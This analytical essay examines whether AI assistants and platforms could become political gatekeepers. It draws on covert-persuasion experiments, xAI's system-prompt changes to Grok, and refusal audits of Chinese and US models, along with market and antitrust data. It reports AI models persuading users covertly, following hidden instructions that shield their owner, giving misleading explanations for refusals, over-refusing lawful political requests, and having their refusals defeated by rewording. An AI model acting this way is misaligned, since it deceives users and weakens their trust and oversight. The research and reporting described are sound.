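A company that wanted to influence its users would probably do so without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each user's view.

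The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about a monthly payment of $1,500, this was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

These results fit with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because the open conversation reproduced their kind of experiment and got a similarly large effect. The covert version was weaker for two reasons. One is that 40% of the group never encountered an argument about basic income, even though the researchers had picked a topic that touches on jobs and money, and had added prompts about the economy to the home page when too few openings arose. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue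 its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on those it reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The effect on those reached is still only a fifth of the open conversation's, so the rarity of openings for the topic explains only a factor of about two in the overall gap. The other reason is that a passing remark is weak. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open one. Fading probably contributed too, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was about twice as large, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating that comparison as causal.

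Repetition did not increase the effect either. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as others, but their views did not shift any further. Epstein's team reports the opposite in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, where repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced increasingly large shifts. But even in Velez and colleagues' experiment, members of the covert group had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, which is a poor test of what daily repetition could do.

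Elections come up in ordinary use even less often than money. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Requests for a voting recommendation, like the Los Angeles voter's, made up about 0.01%.

A gatekeeper could raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. People found even this restrained assistant slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. During the eight weeks, however, they used it about as much as others used the ordinary assistant, and trusted it just as much. A company with few competitors may therefore keep its users even if they are dissatisfied.

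The experiment could also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, but a company could train persuasion into the model or steer it towards slanted sources. The participants knew they were in a study. On the other hand, few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a company might find it harder to move them on abortion or a presidential race.

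### Accuracy and benefit

The most persuasive assistants in the 2025 experiments also made more false claims. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A later version of the same model was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

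False claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up its evidence, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no connection with how much of what it said was false, so they were little help as a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy these systems. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so the decline in accuracy is not inevitable.

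The same ability can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than that of the open argument about basic income. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, mentions other studies in which chatbots eased worries about the HPV vaccine and increased support for action on climate change, bringing people closer to expert opinion on both subjects. But someone had to choose which views the chatbots would promote, and a gatekeeper could choose different ones.

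People can also learn from an assistant that isn't trying to persuade them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 British people to research subjects such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount, and the chatbot users finished 6 to 10% faster. In a further test with 1,711 people, chatbots instructed to persuade or flatter their users changed beliefs no more than an ordinary one did. Other experiments have found much larger effects from persuasion. The difference may be because the persuasive chatbot in this test took a side at random, and so argued for what the user already believed about half the time.

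### What people never see

The effects of leaving information out are harder to study, because people cannot report what they did not see. The Meta experiments tested omission in some ways. Users whose feeds no longer showed reshared posts kept their political opinions but knew less about the news. Studies that paid people to leave Facebook, such as *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, suggest something similar.

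If this pattern holds more widely, a gatekeeper that hid a story would change few people's party or principles, but it could still keep the public from learning that a company had broken the law or that a secret AI project existed. Surveys of political attitudes would show no effect, even though the gatekeeper had achieved its aim. This matters for the argument about epistemic interference, which is more about whether people can see what is happening than about which side they take.

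Assistants can leave out information without anyone intending it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined assistants that remember a user's preference for short answers and then silently drop information the user needs to make a decision. To test whether this led to worse decisions, the researchers had another AI model play a non-expert, read each answer and make a plan. Without a stored preference, 20% of the plans were harmful. With one, the rate was 23% in the worst case and about the same in others. An AI reader can fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a person with a medical or legal question often can't do, so the effect on people is still unknown.

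Omission is also harder to detect. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors can look for it. To find an omission, an auditor would have to know what the answer should have contained, or compare the answer to those from a rival that had no reason to hide the same thing.

### One channel or most of them

Each of these experiments changed one source of information for some people. The participants still had their other apps, their friends and the news, and most people they talked to were outside the experiment. Hadshar and others worry about a situation where most sources lean the same way, for nearly everyone, over many years. Nobody can run that experiment, and there are several reasons to think the existing ones would underestimate the effects of such a situation.

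Influence spreads between people. In 2010 researchers sent 61 million Facebook users a message encouraging them to vote in the US congressional elections. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the message increased turnout by about 60,000 people directly and by another 280,000 through recipients' friends. A study that counted only the recipients would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of this research, notes that changing a feed alters how people interact as well as what each of them sees. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them, partly because people who post for a living would adapt their posts to the new rankings.

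Competing sources also move people back toward their earlier views. Epstein and Li note that a campaign can counter a rival's advertisement with one of its own but cannot counter a dominant search engine. A participant who hears a slanted argument in an experiment may hear the other side the next day, which may partly explain why the effects fade.

How fast they fade makes a great difference over several years. Suppose that slanted sources move public opinion by 1 point every month, and that a fixed fraction r of each shift survives from one month to the next. The total then levels off at

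1 + r + r² + ... = 1/(1 − r).

In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect was left after a month. If r is 0.4, opinion would move by at most 1.7 points, however long the slant continued. If people heard so little from the other side that 90% of the effect survived each month, the limit would be 10 points. The formula is a simplification. In the later experiments, 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, which suggests that some of each shift fades much more slowly than the rest. But the formula shows that we can't predict what would happen in a country with few sources from weeks of evidence in a country with many.

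Other features of the experiments push the estimates up. Volunteers were paid to pay attention, and many answered questions within minutes of seeing the slanted material. Simon expects people to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they distrust. Journalists, competitors and annoyed employees would also have far more chances to find a slant that reached a whole country than one in a study with a few thousand participants. Results from one period may not carry over to another. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a chronological feed lowers users' engagement on average but raises it in about a third of the months examined.

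Whether these experiments overstate or understate a gatekeeper's influence therefore depends on what it controls. If one company slants one service while its rivals leave theirs unchanged, the results of paid conversations are probably much too high, and Velez and colleagues' 1 point is a better guide. If a gatekeeper controls most sources for many years, even the larger figures could be too low, and no experiment shows by how much. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to captured media, so the evidence has to come from places where owners or governments have tried to control the media.

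## Documented cases of owners and governments steering what people see

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, is the best-documented case of interference with an AI assistant's politics. xAI shapes Grok's answers partly through the instructions in its system prompt, which staff can rewrite quickly and easily. In 2025, outsiders detected several changes in Grok's political answers. Musk had publicly demanded some of them, xAI blamed others on employees, and a few look like unwanted side effects.

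### What Musk asked for

In June 2025 an X user complained that Grok was too progressive. Grok had written that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users noticed that its answers leaned further right, and Fortune (2025) quoted an expert who attributed the shift to the new instructions.

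The New York Times later measured the change by asking Grok 41 political questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it named the left. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so rewriting the prompt gave Musk only limited control. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the shift. After a scandal in July, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" wording, but restored it on 15 July. Musk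 says Grok is politically neutral, so he presumably sees such changes as corrections.

Musk may also have used X's feed to promote himself. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking score of his posts by 1,000 after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by Joe Biden. Musk called the report bogus. In 2024 Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of his posts more than doubled from about 13 July, a much bigger rise than other prominent accounts had. But a gunman shot at Donald Trump that day and Musk endorsed Trump, and these events could have attracted readers without any change to the code.

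### What xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how this exposed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added it thinking it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

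At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. The replies appeared to have stopped by the next day, Cheddar reported, but xAI took nearly two days to explain them. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI then started publishing Grok's prompts and promised extra checks on changes to them.

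Musk was promoting the same unfounded claim about South Africa around that time, but there is no public evidence that he ordered either change. The only account of who did comes from xAI. If that account is right, one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X without anyone else's approval, so the company's staff, as well as its owner, had power over what users saw.

### What nobody seems to have ordered

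On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline that day and later apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update the night before had accidentally revived old instructions, live for 16 hours, which told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Before xAI published this account, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, had told Czopek that allowing Grok to be politically incorrect would produce a flood of such posts. The two explanations could both be right, because xAI wanted a less cautious chatbot but probably did not want it to praise Hitler.

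The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4. When people asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Users, including the computer scientist Simon Willison, saw these searches in its reasoning log. Its system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk, so an auditor who read only the prompt would have missed this behavior. Willison thought the model had identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide. The company gave a similar explanation and by 15 July had instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

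Evidence from the 2026 midterm elections is harder to interpret. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

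Search results may explain much of Grok's preference. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of its answers, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers found extra hidden instructions in some requests to Grok, so deliberate steering remains possible. But OpenAI's model was even more one-sided without any known order from its owner, so one-sided answers alone don't show that someone intervened. The researchers used an interface meant for developers, and 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, notes that both companies' public chat apps refused to answer the same question.

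Assistants can also slant their answers towards what each user already thinks. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant was tiny, came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and would not have shown up in tests from a new account.

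### China's rules and what models refuse

Since 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left even harsh criticism online and concentrated on posts that could help people organise. Leaders have a reason to allow some criticism, because they can learn about corruption and grievances from it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models also distinguish between criticism and content that could help people organise.

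They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, for example to sign a petition. Half the requests supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which were otherwise identical. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in English.

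| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from US developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese assistant Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels for petitions in Chinese cities.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise even when the activity supported the government. This resembles the older censorship, but the models also refused 42% of the requests that only criticised a government, which human censors might well have let through. Three of the four models could tell criticism from organising about 95% of the time when asked to classify the requests, so they were not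 simply confused. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be being cautious because they risk punishment for allowing too much. If so, the Chinese government gets broader censorship but learns less about what its citizens are unhappy with.

The models avoided the task without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, so an audit that counted only refusals would miss many evasions. The restrictions were also fairly easy to get round. In a separate test on requests to help with authoritarian abuses such as rigging elections, an automated search for new wordings overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' refusals in English, though few ordinary users would make that much effort.

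These refusals could also come from training data or general caution, so the experiment does not prove that the 2023 rules caused them. Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese and US models on political and non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between the Chinese and US models was 18 points larger for political requests, but a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance.

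### American models and other countries' speech laws

US-made models also seem to protect some foreign rulers from criticism more than others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies by the Oversight Board, Meta's moderation panel. Researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and 14% of requests about five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers made the requests from outside all ten places, using an Australian internet address.

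Refusal rates varied widely between the companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about the restrictive countries and 16% of the rest, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. An assistant whose owner interferes with its politics at home may therefore still readily criticise foreign governments.

The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 once declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it did not make such material about "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it made flyers criticising Donald Trump and King Charles every time the researchers asked. A user who believed its explanation would have had no reason to suspect unequal treatment.

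The Oversight Board could not tell why the models behaved like this, and did not show that any government had asked for it. The cause could be deliberate rules, training data or a developer's wish to protect people who might go to prison for handing out a flyer. It is also unclear how long the pattern had existed before the tests in March 2026. The Board has no formal power over most of the companies whose models it tested, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

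### Pressure from Washington

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other versions to the public. But maintaining separate versions costs money, so a company that wants federal contracts has some reason to adjust the model everyone uses.

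OpenAI responded that it believed ChatGPT already met the standard. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their models. It is hard to tell whether the order changed the models' answers, because the companies already had commercial reasons to appear even-handed.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a draft policy about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the premise that companies do this speculative. The instruction that protected Musk and Trump in February 2025 shows that hidden distortion happens, though that instruction was in a prompt, not in the model's training. Still, such a policy would give federal officials a say in what counts as a distortion.

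### Wrong answers without a motive

Chatbots can also misinform voters without anyone intending it. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested before the November 2026 midterms. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of their answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

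A voter who misses a deadline because of an assistant's mistake loses the vote whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. If an assistant's users mostly favour one party, honest mistakes could make that party lose a close election. But such mistakes are comparatively easy to find and fix, because facts like a polling place's address can be checked. CyberScoop describes tests in three states in which the error rates of two models had fallen to zero by 2026. Omissions were more persistent, with ChatGPT giving incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time.

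### How much steering goes unnoticed

The most blatant interference ended within hours or days because the results were absurd or offensive and users posted them publicly. Subtler changes were harder to find. The New York Times needed copies of old prompts to measure Grok's shift to the right, and the Oversight Board analysed 13,524 responses to show a difference in refusals that no single user could see. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked sees a refusal.

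Much of this investigation also depended on access that a company trying to hide a slant could withhold. xAI published its prompts, showed users Grok's reasoning and sold a version without the political instructions.

The known cases cannot show how often subtle steering happens. Suppose companies made ten clumsy changes and ten subtle ones, and outsiders caught nine of the clumsy changes but only one of the subtle ones. The public might conclude that abuse is nearly always crude and soon discovered, although half of the changes had gone unnoticed.

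Even so, the Grok cases are best classed as ordinary political harms. Users and journalists exposed them, xAI reversed several, and people could switch to another assistant. Grok briefly protected Musk, which makes Hadshar's worry about assistants that protect their makers more plausible. But the cases give no reason to think that such protection would last or that people could not recover from it.

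### Whether a large firm can resist a state

Mitra and colleagues fear that a centralised system gives an authoritarian government a single target to capture. The Chinese results suggest that a government with enough power over every company does not need a single target. The four Chinese models come from competing developers, yet none of them helps people who want to organise a petition in Beijing. Concentration probably matters more where a government has to rely on informal pressure, because officials can influence a few companies more easily than hundreds.

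Large companies have more means to resist government demands. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and gave up most of its business there, a loss that a smaller company dependent on the country might not have survived. But this did little for Chinese users, who still had Baidu's censored results. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies have also developed policies on when to resist such demands. When they comply, they can hide a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. It is harder to limit a restriction to one country if it is part of an AI model, because copies used abroad then have it too.

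A company strong enough to defy a censor can also defy a legitimate regulator, as Meta tried to do in Nigeria. Size also protects a company better against foreign governments than against its own. Google could leave China, but it could not easily leave the United States, where it has its headquarters and where the government can offer it contracts, block its acquisitions or sue to break it up. The home government matters most to the risk that rulers and technology companies might together take permanent control. A company's defiance of foreign governments is weak evidence that it would defy its own.

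## How concentrated control is today and whether it can be undone

Concentrated control of information can be an existential danger only if people cannot undo it. Users could weaken it by switching to rivals or leaving altogether. Courts and regulators could limit it, and voters could remove a government that had taken control of the news. All of these have happened before, but mostly with older kinds of media.

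### Who has the audience

Google had 91.05% of the world search market in October 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). Its average yearly share has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010, according to calculations from StatCounter data in MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). The 2026 average gives a score of about 8,200 out of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration.

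Social media is less concentrated. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, found that 43% used Facebook for news, 34% YouTube, 26% Instagram and 20% TikTok. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google owns YouTube, so two companies account for much of this audience. For the first time, more people got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or news organisations' websites and apps (51%).

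The platforms took the lead mainly because other sources declined. Since 2020, use of television news has fallen by 13 points and use of news websites by 12, while use of social media and video networks has stayed about the same. This still makes the platforms more powerful by Prat's measure, attention share. Someone who gets news from television, radio, a newspaper's website and Facebook gives Facebook a quarter of her attention. If she gives up television news and the website, Facebook's share rises to half without it gaining a user. The share of people who rely only on social media and video networks for news has doubled since 2020, from 6% to 12%. These people may still see posts from dozens of outlets, but a few companies' recommendation algorithms determine which ones.

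AI assistants have a much smaller news audience. Weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but did not grow in the US, Britain, France or Germany. It was 16% among people under 35 and 4% in Britain. Election questions may attract more people. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms.

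People who ask assistants about the news also tend to follow it closely elsewhere. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. For now, the typical person who gets news from an assistant has many other sources that could contradict it. Trust in chatbots is also low, with only 20% of people trusting news from them, compared with 37% for news in general.

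Estimates of ChatGPT's market share vary with what is counted. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives it 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest assistants in October 2026. Graphite's estimate, which counts sessions on apps as well as websites, is more than 81% across six assistants (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reported app data that put ChatGPT at 45.3%, down from 69.1% a year earlier, and Grok at 15.2%, though Grok gets only 1.9% of web visits. Web visits also exclude the AI answers inside Google's search page and Meta's apps, which reach people who never chose an assistant.

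### Where publishers' readers go

News organisations depend on these companies for readers, but are getting fewer readers from them. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. Publishers expect search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years. AI summaries are a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one, because Google mostly leaves them out of searches for hard news.

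Chatbots replace very little of this traffic. In September 2026 they supplied 0.52% of visits to the thousand most popular websites, while ordinary search supplied 28 times as much (locaihost_data, 2026, *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits*). Even if chatbots sent ten times as many readers, they would send just over a third of what search sends now. In the survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source, but people may overstate this.

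A publisher can also lose much of its audience because of a single change by Google. In the second half of 2025, Reach, a large British newspaper company, lost 46% of its traffic from Google Discover, a personalised feed on phones. Reach's chief executive said that Discover had begun to favour video and posts by ordinary users. The newspapers had no say in the change, though Google may have made it because users preferred it.

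Some publishers now sell AI companies the right to use their articles, as News Corp did in a 2024 deal with OpenAI. Sine (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* that some of these agreements help ensure the publisher appears prominently in AI answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells website addresses and would lose business if people stopped visiting websites. But the concern is reasonable, because a reader can't tell whether an assistant cites a newspaper because its report was the best one or because the two companies have a contract. Large publishers are also better placed to negotiate than local papers.

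The fees could keep newsrooms open, but they also give newspapers a reason not to antagonise the companies that pay them. This conflict of interest doesn't show that any paper has softened its coverage. The loss of readers may be the greater danger, because it could close outlets that would otherwise investigate political steering by chatbots. Reporters and researchers uncovered most of the known cases.

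### Whether rivals gain users

In late 2026 the top-ranked AI model changed within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 28 October, but by 18 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind. On 1 December Amazon released one called Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

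A better model attracts users only if they know about it and have access to it. Carbon was open only to selected users when it took the lead, so it could not have drawn many people away from ChatGPT. Over a longer period, though, its rivals have gained a large audience. The table shows each assistant's share of web visits among the seven that Momentic tracks.

| Assistant | February 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
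|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Grok, Perplexity and Copilot | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

These shares imply that the HHI fell from about 6,040 to 3,970 in twenty months. The market is still highly concentrated, but search has had no comparable fall since 2010.

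ChatGPT's visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while Gemini's more than doubled and Claude's rose more than sixfold. Some of the new visits probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT and added a second assistant. Because they could compare answers, OpenAI would have less influence over them even without losing them as users.

Smaller companies have done less well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, attracted a burst of interest in early 2025 and then lost most of its share. Perplexity's web visits fell by 60% in a year. By contrast, Gemini could draw on Google's existing products, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has billions of dollars from Google and Amazon. Competition has so far turned a market with one dominant firm into one with three large firms. In Hadshar's Apex story, competing assistants fail to protect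 the public because their owners want the same thing, and three companies could share an interest almost as easily as two.

Open-weight models offer some protection against concentrated control. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a university or newspaper could run its own assistant if the large companies became untrustworthy. It would still need computing power and an audience, and it would have to check what the developer had built into the model. Many of the best open-weight models come from China and could carry the kind of political refusals that Liu and colleagues measured.

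New competitors were slow to enter broadcasting too, often because the law kept them out. The BBC had a legal monopoly on British television until 1955, when a commercial rival authorized by Parliament began broadcasting. In the United States, three networks still drew about nine in ten prime-time viewers in the late 1970s. Cable television, helped by looser regulation, then ended their dominance, which had lasted for decades and looked secure for most of that time.

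### Whether users leave

People have abandoned dominant services before. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, recalls that AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos were popular search engines before Google offered better results. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp owned newspapers and television channels around the world when it bought MySpace, then the leading social network, for $580 million in 2005. Most users still moved to Facebook, and News Corp sold the site six years later for about $35 million.

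There was a smaller exodus in 2026, when a wave of people left ChatGPT in a protest they called "QuitGPT". Statcounter (2026) links the protest to a rise in Claude's web visits from 290 million in February to 614 million in March. Claude's visits continued to rise after the protest subsided. But ChatGPT's visits never dropped below 5.35 billion a month, so the protest helped a competitor more than it hurt OpenAI.

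People stay with a service for different reasons. They stay on a social network mainly because leaving alone would mean losing contact with friends or an audience. An AI assistant's memory of past conversations may make it more useful than a new one, though people can try a second assistant without giving up the first. People stay with a search engine partly because it is the default. In 2022 Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, which suggests Google expected some people to use another search engine otherwise.

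Users may also care too little about news to leave a platform over how it handles news. Most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they see news there only because they are online for other reasons. If Facebook buried one party's posts, many users would stay to see family photographs.

Television provides better evidence, because researchers can observe what happens when a station changes owners. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) studies acquisitions by Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, the three largest American owners of local stations. Together they control 40% of all stations that produce news. The paper uses transcripts of almost all local newscasts to compare the acquired stations, before and after purchase, with others in the same market.

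The effect on content depended on the buyer. Stations that Sinclair bought cut their coverage of local events and local politics by about 10%. Stations that Nexstar bought increased theirs by a similar amount, and Gray's purchases had no significant effect. But advertising increased at both Sinclair's and Nexstar's new stations. So you can't tell from the number of stations a company owns what it will do with them, which supports Prat's decision to measure what an owner could do instead of guessing at motives.

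Sinclair's stations lost no measurable audience despite having less local news and more advertising, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 2.7%. Martin and colleagues conclude that the risk of losing viewers does little to restrain an owner who wants to interfere with the news. Similarly, in an experiment by Velez and colleagues, people kept using a covertly biased assistant about as much as an ordinary one. People will leave a service that becomes much worse than a rival, but these findings suggest they are unlikely to leave over a moderate political slant.

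### What courts and regulators have done

Viewers of Sinclair's stations did not become measurably worse at identifying their representatives in Congress. Martin and colleagues attribute this partly to ownership limits. In the years they studied, a company could normally own only one of the four most-watched stations in a local market, and its stations could reach no more than 39% of the national audience. Sinclair could change one station's news, but viewers could still watch the others. The effect on knowledge was larger where the station Sinclair bought had more of the local news audience.

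No comparable limit exists for search engines, so American authorities have had to use competition law. They sued Google over its search business in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. But in September 2025 he refused to ban the payments. According to Vaheesan, Mehta cited the harm a ban would do to the companies that receive them and the competition Google now faces from AI. Vaheesan calls the outcome a whimper, though he works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side.

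Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the finding that it broke the law. The states that sued want a ban on payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google and the Justice Department have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began and about four years after ChatGPT was released.

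Google and the authorities disagree about what the existing order requires. Google says the authorities are demanding measures the court never intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. A remedy can therefore lose much of its force before a competitor benefits from it.

The Federal Trade Commission did worse in its attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge found that it had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users. The commission has appealed. In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business, although she had ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of that market. US agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google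 Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

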